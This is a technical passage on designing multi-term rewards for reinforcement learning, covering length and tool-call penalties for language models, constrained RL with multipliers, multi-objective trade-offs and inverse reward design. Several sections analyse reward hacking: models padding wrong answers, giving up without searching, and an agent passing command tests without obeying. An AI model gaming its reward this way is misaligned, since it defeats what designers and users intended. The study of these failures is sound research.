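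Arora and Zanette avoid this because every wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, chose a compromise for their reasoning model. They first calculate a length score:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The shortest and longest lengths come from the answers to the same question. A correct answer receives λ, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives λ if λ is negative and 0 otherwise. The developers multiply the result by a weight and add it to the reward for correctness. If the four answers in the example were all wrong, they would receive 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5. The model would learn to avoid the longest wrong answers, but shortening a wrong answer from 2,000 tokens to 1,000 would not raise its reward.

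Kimi k1.5's developers also trained the model without the length penalty at first and added it later, much as Knox and colleagues suggested for the crash penalty in driving. A version trained for short reasoning scored 60.8% on AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reverses the length term after a failure, as Toubman's air combat reward did with time and missiles. The reward for a correct answer ranges from 2 points if it is very short to 1 point if it is close to the length limit. The penalty for a wrong answer ranges from 10 points if it is very short to nothing if it is close to the limit. Going over the limit also loses 10 points.

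Suppose a model has the same chance p of being right whether its answer is very short or very long. The short answer earns 2p − 10(1 − p) on average and the long one earns p, so the short answer is better only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. The reward thus favours brevity on questions the model can nearly always answer and longer work on the others. But it also favours padding, because a model that does not know how to solve a problem can avoid a penalty of up to 10 points by adding useless text.

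The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two related methods. AutoThink also rewards short correct answers and long wrong ones. Su and Cardie adjust the weight of the length penalty during training according to the model's current accuracy.

### Normalising each term separately

Leaving out the division is one way to keep the designer's weights. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division but applies it to each term separately. For each term, it subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. It then multiplies the results by the weights, adds them up, and rescales the resulting advantages across all the questions in the batch.

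When all the answers are correct, the correctness term contributes nothing and the length advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 times the weight. The final rescaling is the same for every question, so a small weight on length now makes length count for less than correctness does on other questions. But if the length term also applies to wrong answers, a model trained with GDPO can still learn to give short wrong answers.

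Normalising each reward term separately also helps when the terms have different ranges. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that otherwise the terms that vary most can dominate.

However, GDPO also changes the relative weights of the reward terms, because a term gets more influence the less it varies. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct, 15 of 16 stay within a length limit, and each success adds 1 point to the reward. After separate normalisation with equal weights, being correct raises an answer's advantage by 2 and staying within the limit raises it by 4.1, so the length limit counts about twice as much as correctness in this group.

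Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on mathematics problems. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for using no more than 4,000 tokens. In a second version, it earned the length point only if the answer was correct. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over the limit | MATH accuracy | MATH answers over the limit |
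|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 93.6% | 26.0% |
| GRPO, length point for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 94.1% | 0.5% |
| GDPO, length point for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% | 93.9% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, length point only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 93.2% | 2.7% |
| GDPO, length point only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% | 93.9% | 1.4% |

The length limit did no clear harm on MATH, where most answers were already short enough. On AIME, rewarding any short answer lowered accuracy by 5.2 points with GRPO and 2.3 points with GDPO. A different model, with 4 billion parameters, lost 9.1 and 6.8 points. The best combination was GDPO with the length point given only for correct answers. It brought most answers under the limit and raised AIME accuracy by 2.3 points. That is only about 11 more correct answers in 480 attempts, but there is no sign that accuracy fell.

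The training curves for a smaller model suggest why it helps to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. When any answer could earn the length point, the model reached nearly the full length score within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Writing less is much easier than solving a competition problem, so the model learned brevity first.

For the same reason, the weights had less effect than expected. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. It clearly rose only at 0.25. GDPO was also insensitive to these changes, so the cancellation in GRPO can't be the whole explanation. When the model earned the length point only for correct answers, lowering the weight steadily increased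 the share of long answers under both methods, so the designer could use the weight to adjust the trade-off.

Arora and Zanette's remedy of leaving out the division did badly in another of Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a small model to call tools, with up to 1 point for the right format and between −3 and 3 points for the right calls. The model's outputs had the correct format 76% of the time after training with GRPO and 81% after GDPO. Without the division, no output had the correct format in any of five runs. One likely reason is that the score for correct calls has six times the range of the format score, so it dominated training. Arora and Zanette's reward doesn't have this problem because it always lies between 0 and 1.

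GDPO also worked with three reward terms. For programming problems, Liu and colleagues added a point for code that runs without errors. On the CodeContests problems, the share of programs with such errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the share of tests passed stayed about the same (65.8% and 65.6%). An extra term can therefore bring a benefit without lowering the main score, at least when it measures something that working code needs anyway.

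### Charging for tool calls

Wang and colleagues applied a similar idea to tools. They first tried adding a reward for using few tools to the reward for a correct answer. The model learned to earn more by making fewer calls without getting the answer right, much as the wolf learned to run into a rock. They therefore multiplied the two parts instead:

reward = correct × cos(mπ / (2m + c))

Here m is the number of tool calls, and c controls how quickly the reward falls. Wang and colleagues set c to the maximum number of calls, which was four for searches. A wrong answer earns nothing, while a correct answer earns 1 with no searches, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two, 0.59 with three and 0.50 with four.

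Multiplying removes the reward for making fewer tool calls when the answer is wrong, but the model can still gain by giving up some accuracy to avoid a call. Suppose one search raises its chance of a correct answer from 70% to 80%. Without searching it earns 0.70 on average, and with the search it earns 0.8 × 0.866 = 0.69, so training would favour the less accurate option. That may be the right choice if searches are expensive, but the formula doesn't include the actual price of a search.

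The next table compares this reward with Search-R1, a method that rewards only correct answers, on a set of factual questions. Wang and colleagues used models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and two training algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The formula above is the PPO version.

| Model and algorithm | Accuracy, Search-R1 | Accuracy, with cost term | Searches per question, Search-R1 | Searches per question, with cost term |
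|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 39.9% | 44.4% | 1.70 | 0.99 |

With PPO, the same formula led to very different trade-offs in the two models. The smaller model saved about 15 searches for every correct answer it lost, and the larger one saved about 750. With GRPO, accuracy rose while searches fell. This may be partly because training with GRPO tends to collapse after a while, and the penalty on searches delayed the collapse. Wang and colleagues report only one setting of the reward's constants, so we can't tell from their results how sensitive the trade-off is to them.

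They also changed the prompt in the search experiments to tell the model to search only when necessary, so the reward may not fully explain those results. The prompt stayed the same in their experiments with a code tool, where a 7-billion-parameter model reduced its calls from 2.1 to 0.7 per problem on AIME 2024 without losing accuracy. On AIME 2025 it made 0.8 calls instead of 2.1 and solved one fewer of the 30 problems. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the method as reducing redundant calls without sacrificing correctness, which is true of only some of these results.

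The GRPO version compares the number of calls with n, the fewest calls that any correct answer to the same question has used so far. An answer with n calls earns the full reward. If n is zero, the formula is the same as for PPO. Comparing with n avoids penalising searches that seem necessary, but one lucky guess without a search permanently sets n to zero, after which a correct answer with one search earns only 0.87. *CARE-PO* (2026) similarly criticises the method because its standard for efficient tool use drifts as the model's behaviour changes.

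GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also strengthens the penalty. Suppose all the answers in a group are correct, half without a search and half with one. The rewards are 1 and 0.87, but the advantages are 1 and −1. A group with half its answers correct and half wrong would have the same advantages, so on that question training discourages an unnecessary search as strongly as it would discourage a mistake.

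The protection for wrong answers disappears if the reward also gives points for correct format. Wang and colleagues allow a version that multiplies the tool score by the sum of the correctness and format rewards. A wrong answer in the correct format then gets a higher reward if it makes fewer tool calls. They consider this reasonable, because a failed attempt should at least use few calls. But if every answer in a GRPO group is wrong, this small difference again becomes the whole training signal, and the model learns to give up without searching.

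### Measuring efficiency in agents that use tools

Wang and colleagues judge efficiency mainly by tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. This measure can improve while accuracy falls, as it did for the 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, where productivity rose by 51% and accuracy fell by almost 5 points. A model that answered 20% of questions correctly and made one call per 20 questions would have a productivity of 4, almost three times the best figure in their search experiments. Reporting accuracy and tool calls separately, as Jung and colleagues did with wins and missiles, is therefore more informative.

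*AdaTIR* (2026) adjusts training to each problem's difficulty and reports 3.6 times the tool productivity of Wang and colleagues' method on AIME. But AdaTIR could make at most one tool call per problem, while the older method could make up to three in its published results. The difference in limits may explain part of the gap.

*Act Wisely* (Yan and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the penalty for tool use from competing with the reward for correctness. It trains a model that works with images and text to solve the task first, and then to rely less on tools. Yan and colleagues report that tool calls fell by orders of magnitude while accuracy rose. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains one model to coordinate various tools and other models, with a reward for correctness, efficiency and the user's preferences.

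*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) treats correctness as the main aim and everything else as secondary. It finds that PPO, GRPO and GDPO can all cut tool calls further than its own method, but with lower or less stable accuracy. The problem was worst with PPO, which quickly earned more reward for short answers in the mathematics experiments while its accuracy dropped sharply. In the tool experiments, large cuts in tool use could come with unstable or lower accuracy on problems of medium and high difficulty. The paper is promoting its own method, so independent tests would be useful. However, its results agree with Liu and colleagues' finding that a length reward did the most damage on the hardest problems.

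## Budgets, adjustable weights and inferred goals in place of fixed weights

A designer may prefer a policy that no weighted sum will select. Suppose an agent can learn only three policies, each scored from 0 to 1 on winning and on thrift. The last three columns give the weighted sum for three weights on winning, with the remainder on thrift.

| Policy | Winning | Thrift | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
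|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-out | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | **0.5** | **0.8** |
| Frugal | 0 | 1 | **0.8** | **0.5** | 0.2 |
| Balanced | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The balanced policy scores 0.4 under any weights. Since the two weights add up to 1, at least one is 0.5 or more, so either the all-out or the frugal policy always scores higher. Yet a designer could easily want the balanced policy, because an agent that never wins is useless and one that always uses up its resources may be too expensive. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives a similar example, in which a mine owner prefers a site with a little of two minerals to richer sites with only one because the mixed site serves more kinds of clients.

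The problem mostly disappears if the agent may choose between policies at random. If it flips a coin before each episode to decide between playing all-out and playing frugally, it averages 0.5 on both scores, which beats the balanced policy. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one score without doing worse on another. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that once random policies are allowed, every Pareto-optimal policy has the highest weighted score, possibly tied with others, for some set of weights.

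Training may not find an even mixture, however, even though it is among the best policies. At equal weights, the all-out policy, the frugal policy and every mixture of them score 0.5, so the reward does not favor an even mixture over the others. With any other weights, one of the two extremes is best. The coin flip also balances only the averages, since each episode is still either all-out or frugal. The survey notes that flipping a coin may be unacceptable in some settings, such as choosing a patient's treatment.

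Another option is to replace the weighted sum with the Tchebycheff function, which *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* recommends. The designer sets an ambitious target for each score, and the function ranks policies by their largest weighted shortfall, smallest first. With a target of 1 for both scores and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for the all-out and frugal policies and 0.3 for the balanced one, so the balanced policy ranks best.

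However, such scores do not add up over time. In an example from the survey, the target is 3 on each of two objectives, and an agent earns 3 on one objective at the first step and 3 on the other at the second. Each step alone scores about −1.5, but together they reach the target and score 0. Standard learning algorithms rely on adding up rewards step by step, so they cannot use this function directly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports that weighted sums remain by far the most popular choice, and this may be one reason why.

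### Budgets and the multiplier

A designer who cares only about winning can drop the extra terms, as Toubman did with the probability-of-kill reward. If time or missiles matter too, the designer can set a limit on them instead of a weight. In this approach, called constrained reinforcement learning, the agent tries to win as often as possible while keeping its average use below the limit. Any policy that keeps to the limit ranks above any policy that breaks it.

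In the example above, a designer could require a thrift score of at least 0.4 and maximize wins within that limit. The balanced policy is then best, because the all-out policy breaks the limit and the frugal one wins less. If the agent may mix policies, it can do better by playing all-out in 60% of episodes and frugally in the rest, which gives average scores of 0.6 for winning and 0.4 for thrift.

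The usual way to train such an agent combines the goal and the limit in one formula, the Lagrangian. For a limit on missiles it is:

L = win rate − λ · (average missiles fired − limit)

The agent tries to make L as large as possible, while a second process adjusts λ (lambda), the multiplier, to make L as small as possible without letting λ go below zero. For a given λ, the limit only adds the same constant to every policy's score. The agent is therefore training on a composite reward of 1 for a win minus λ for each missile. The multiplier is a weight, but training sets it instead of the designer:

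new λ = max(0, λ + step size · (average missiles fired − limit))

Suppose the limit is 2 missiles per fight, λ is 0.05 and the step size is 0.01. If the agent averages 3.5 missiles per fight, λ rises to 0.05 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.065. The penalty for each missile now offsets a gain of 6.5 percentage points in win probability, up from 5. If the agent then cuts back to 1.6 missiles, λ falls to 0.065 − 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.061.

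The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. After training, the designer can also use its value to decide whether to change the limit. If the multiplier λ settles at 0.06, allowing slightly more missiles would raise the win rate by about 6 percentage points per extra missile. A designer who thinks a missile is worth less than that should raise the limit.

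In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on a video-game task. The agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They first tried a weighted sum, testing seven values for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

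With only the marker penalty, all seven runs met the requirement and many also did the task well. With penalties for the marker and lava, 2 of 49 runs did both. With all three penalties, none of the 343 runs did. Testing only seven values per penalty is coarse, so good weights may exist between those tested, but a designer working by hand would try far fewer than 343 combinations.

With multipliers, the agent learned to meet five limits at once and still reach the goal, but this required bounding the multipliers and adding an extra limit on failure. Each of these runs lasted 10 million steps. The 343 failed runs lasted 3 million steps each, or about a billion in total. The comparison is loose because the runs differed in length and number of limits, but the gap in computation is very large.

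### What the designer still has to choose

A designer who uses a budget still has to decide what to measure and where to set the limit. Roy and colleagues note that limits are hard to choose by intuition, and that other researchers first trained an agent without limits to see what values were typical. Roy's team made the choice easier by recording only whether a behaviour occurs at each step. The limit is then a share of time, such as 1% of steps in lava, which people can judge without knowing the scale of the reward.

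A limit that is too loose has no effect, because the multiplier falls to zero. An impossible limit can make the multiplier grow until training collapses, as happened when Roy and colleagues told an agent never to touch the ground. They prevented the collapse by rescaling the multipliers so that their sum plus the weight on the main reward is always 1.

Limits that are achievable one at a time can also be too demanding together. With all five limits in force, the agent met every one but never learned to reach the goal. It had found an easy way to avoid penalties, like the agent that chose the null action to avoid those on acceleration. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding another limit, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. Learning was fastest when the multiplier for this limit could also raise the weight on the main reward, which is given for progress towards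 the goal.

Even a sensible budget limits only average use. An agent allowed two missiles per fight may fire four in half its fights and none in the others. It also has no reason to fire one missile when two are allowed. A budget therefore suits a designer who does not care about fuel until the reserve runs low, but not one who wants to save as much fuel as possible.

The multiplier can also swing back and forth. In the three-policy example with a thrift limit of 0.4, the all-out policy is best when λ is below 1 and the frugal policy is best when it is above 1. The balanced policy is never best, because for any fixed λ the agent is still training on a weighted sum. The multiplier therefore rises past 1 while the agent plays all-out, then falls once the agent becomes frugal. The average over training may meet the limit even though the final policy does not. Policies that can randomize their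 actions can settle in between, but training may still overshoot.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent breaks the limit if the multiplier reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if it reacts too strongly. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces part of the problem to the formula. For a given policy, the value of λ that minimizes L is zero if the policy is under the limit and the highest allowed value if it is over. The paper adds a term that makes this value change gradually. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a method from control engineering and reports less oscillation, though only in simulation.

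These remedies also have settings to tune. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires an upper bound on its multiplier, which is chosen by testing eight fixed values between 0.3 and 1,000. The bound is 1 in one task, 10 in two others and 30 in the remaining two. Using a budget therefore still requires a search, but for settings that matter less than the weight it replaces.

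### Choosing the trade-off after training

Designers can also postpone the choice of weights. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a transport system that has to balance travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Planning a new policy every day may take too long, so the operator can compute a set of policies in advance, including the best one for every possible price, and pick from it each day.

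The careful, brisk and rushed policies from the earlier example form such a set. With the outcome weight at 0.8, careful play is best for speed weights up to about 0.13, brisk play from there to 0.5, and rushed play above 0.5. A designer who sees all three can compare an 80% win rate at a speed score of 0.2 with a 75% win rate at 0.5 without thinking about weights. The survey argues that people find it much easier to choose between actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, especially when a committee has to agree.

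Instead of storing many policies, researchers can train one network that takes the weights as an input, as Sisask and colleagues did for simulated drivers. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents networks of this kind that cover a continuous range of trade-offs. According to the paper, they still cannot reach policies like the balanced one, because each setting of the input defines a weighted sum of the objectives. *gTLO* (2022) criticizes earlier methods for the same limitation and proposes a non-linear method.

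Non-linear methods can fail in other ways. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) examines an agent that rejects any action whose average result on one objective falls below a threshold, then picks the fastest remaining action. When chance affects outcomes, the agent can settle on a policy that is worse, even on average, than the one the designer wanted.

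### Commands in a strategy game

People often find it more natural to give an agent instructions than weights. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, published this month, combines instructions with the multipliers described above. It comes from NLR, the Dutch laboratory behind the air combat experiments, and uses μRTS, the game in which Huang and colleagues trained their agent.

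The agent receives four commands at a time, covering its economy, the type of army, the army's position and the use of its workers. The 16 possible commands form 192 combinations. Each command has a test for success. For example, the command to build heavy units succeeds if the agent produces at least three new combat units and at least 75% of them are heavy.

The game reward is still a hand-weighted sum, but its weights differ from those of 2021:

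| Event | Points in 2021 | Points in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Win, loss | +10, −10 | +10, −10 |
| Ordering or producing a combat unit | 4 | 0.5 |
| Attacking | 1 | 0.6 |
| Harvesting or returning a resource | 1 | 0.3 |
| Constructing a building | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Producing a worker | 1 | 0 |

Under the new weights, the difference between winning and losing is worth 40 extra combat units before discounting, up from five. The paper still warns that the smaller terms may rank policies differently from the win rate.

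The agent maximises this reward subject to a limit for each command, which must succeed at least 80% of the time. Each command has its own multiplier, which starts at 0.3 and must stay between 0.05 and 1:

new λ = λ + 0.01 · (0.8 − success rate)

If a command succeeds 60% of the time, its multiplier rises by 0.002 per update and would take 350 of the roughly 8,370 training updates to go from 0.3 to 1. If a command makes no progress for a long time while its multiplier is near the maximum, the system temporarily lowers the multiplier to 0.05 so that an impossible command cannot dominate training. As in GDPO, the system normalises the game reward and the command rewards separately before applying the multipliers.

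A second program, the strategist, chooses the commands. It records which combinations have won against which kinds of opponent, and it estimates which kind it is facing from what it has seen of the enemy. Leenders and colleagues compared the whole system with an agent that received no commands but had the same game reward, basic network, opponents and number of training steps. Each agent played 100 games against each of 12 opponents on one map. The table shows the share of decided games won against the four strongest. For the last column, the researchers used separate games to pick one combination of commands for each opponent, then kept it fixed.

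| Opponent | No commands | Strategist | Fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI | 1.0% | 34.4% | 47.0% |
| TMA | 100% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| Agent from Gym-μRTS | 61.2% | 92.9% | 89.8% |
| ObiBotKenobi | 54.5% | 97.0% | 100% |

The system did significantly better against three of these opponents, two of which neither agent had met in training. Both agents won at least 96% of their games against the other eight. The agent without commands had learned a narrow plan for some opponents. It attacked TMA with workers early in the game and won every time, but it lost 98 of 100 games against RAISocketAI with the same attack.

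Fixed commands did about as well as commands chosen during play, so the improvement does not come from choosing them during play. Leenders and colleagues credit training with commands, which gives the agent practice in many styles of play. The experiment cannot show that the limits and multipliers were responsible, because the commanded agent was also trained directly on which units to build and received many extra hand-written rewards for following commands, such as 12 points for most successes. Each agent also comes from a single training run, so part of the difference could be luck.

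At the end of training, each of the 16 commands succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, at or close to the target. Leenders and colleagues then froze the agent, gave it different commands mid-game, and compared what happened in 134 games.

| Command | Measure | With a reference command | With this command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build heavy units | Heavy share of new army | 0% | 100% |
| Grow the economy | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
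| Attack | Army position (0 = own base, 1 = enemy base) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| Harass with workers | Share of workers in enemy half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The commands for the economy and the army's composition worked, and could decide a game. Against one opponent, asking for heavy instead of light units turned eight wins out of eight into eight losses. But the commands to attack and to harass had no measurable effect, even though both had succeeded 79% of the time in training. The attack command was available only once the agent had an army, and by then the test for success was often easy to pass anyway. The success rate was used as a proxy for obedience, but the agent could succeed without obeying. Leenders and colleagues recommend measuring the difference a command makes from the same starting position.

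Although nobody had to choose the system's 16 multipliers, which ended between 0.05 and 0.83, people still set the game weights, the rewards for following commands, and the thresholds and deadlines for success by hand.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Early stopping limits the harm from wrong weights but does not correct them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues try to infer the right weights in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). They treat the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the true objective, but only for the environments the designer had in mind. If those environments contained no lava, a reward without a lava penalty does not show that the designer thinks lava is harmless.

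Their method starts with a model of the designer, who usually writes rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment but sometimes makes mistakes:

P(written weights | true weights) = exp(β · true return) / Z

The true return is what the agent would earn on average under the true weights if it trained on the written ones. β (beta) sets how reliable the designer is. At zero, the designer picks weights at random, and a high β means nearly perfect choices. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then turns the formula around:

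P(true weights | written weights) ∝ P(written weights | true weights) · P(true weights)

The last factor is how plausible the true weights seemed beforehand.

As an invented example, suppose a designer can write only two rewards, one that penalises grass and one that ignores it, and β is 1. If grass is bad, the first reward leads to a true return of 8 and the second to 5, so the designer writes the first with a probability of e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁵), or 95%. If grass is harmless, avoiding it wastes time and the returns are 8 and 10, so the designer writes the first with a probability of 12%. If both possibilities were considered equally likely at first, seeing the designer penalise grass raises the probability that it is bad from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.12), or 89%.

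Lava, by contrast, is absent from the training environment, so its true weight has no effect on any return there. The designer is equally likely to write the same reward whether lava is deadly or harmless. Seeing that reward therefore doesn't change the robot's probability that lava is bad, and its estimate still reflects its uncertainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava, which the written reward did not penalise. The robot sampled a set of plausible true weights and planned its route for the worst of them. It mostly avoided the lava, while a robot that planned with the written reward alone went through it when that gave a better route.

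In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training but different readings for lava, which one classified as the target and the other as grass. The written reward relied on one sensor. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors classified as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a racing game in which points and winning go together when the designer writes the reward but later stop doing so.

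In a harder task, the robot had no sensor for lava and only 50 raw measurements of each square. The method still helped when the designer's reward used these measurements directly. Both the cautious and the literal robot did worse when the reward instead relied on a program that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. This program was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot's inference became harder because it had to explain behaviour based on these labels with a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

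A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses good things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure. The method also takes a lot of computation. To calculate Z exactly, a program would have to work out the best behaviour for every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to approximate it even in a small grid. They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the measurements, so the method may fail if the right measurement is missing.

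The weakest part of inverse reward design may be its model of the designer. It treats mistakes as random, but Booth and colleagues found that people tend to make the same mistake, judging each situation separately and forgetting how rewards add up. Participant P25 wrote a reward that the agent could maximize by staying at the water. If the layouts P25 had in mind included the long layout, inverse reward design would treat this as evidence that P25 wanted the agent to stay there. A lower β would weaken that conclusion, but it would also make the agent learn less from every well-written reward.

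### Separate weights for each environment

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same inference to make the designer's work easier. A designer usually needs one set of weights that works in several environments, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one often spoils it in another. They let designers choose weights for each environment separately. A program then looks for true weights that would explain all of these choices, by multiplying their probabilities:

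P(true weights | all written weights) ∝ P(true weights) · P₁ · P₂ · … · Pₙ

Each P is the probability of the weights written for one environment, from the formula above.

They tested the method with 30 people on a grid task and 60 people who set four weights for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to keep a suitable distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Every participant used sliders to set the weights under both methods. Across the two studies, designing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them. In new environments, the resulting rewards lost 69.8% less of the achievable true return. Participants also rated the process much easier.

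Part of the gain could have come from the inference rather than from designing a reward for each environment separately. To check this, Ratner and colleagues also applied the inference to the single rewards that people had written for all environments together. This improved the single rewards in the grid task, which is some independent support for inverse reward design. The separately designed rewards were still significantly better in both tasks.

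The advantage of separate design depends on how well the problem divides into parts. In further grid experiments with a wider range of problems, separate design took 25.7% less time and reduced the loss by 43.6%. It clearly saved time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. It did about as well as the usual method when every environment contained all five types of terrain, since the designer then had to balance all five at once anyway.

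The researchers showed online workers the path the robot should take, so the workers only had to find weights that produced it. A real designer also has to decide what the robot should do. The robot then planned with the average of the plausible weights, which is simpler than planning for the worst case but loses the caution that kept the earlier robot out of the lava.
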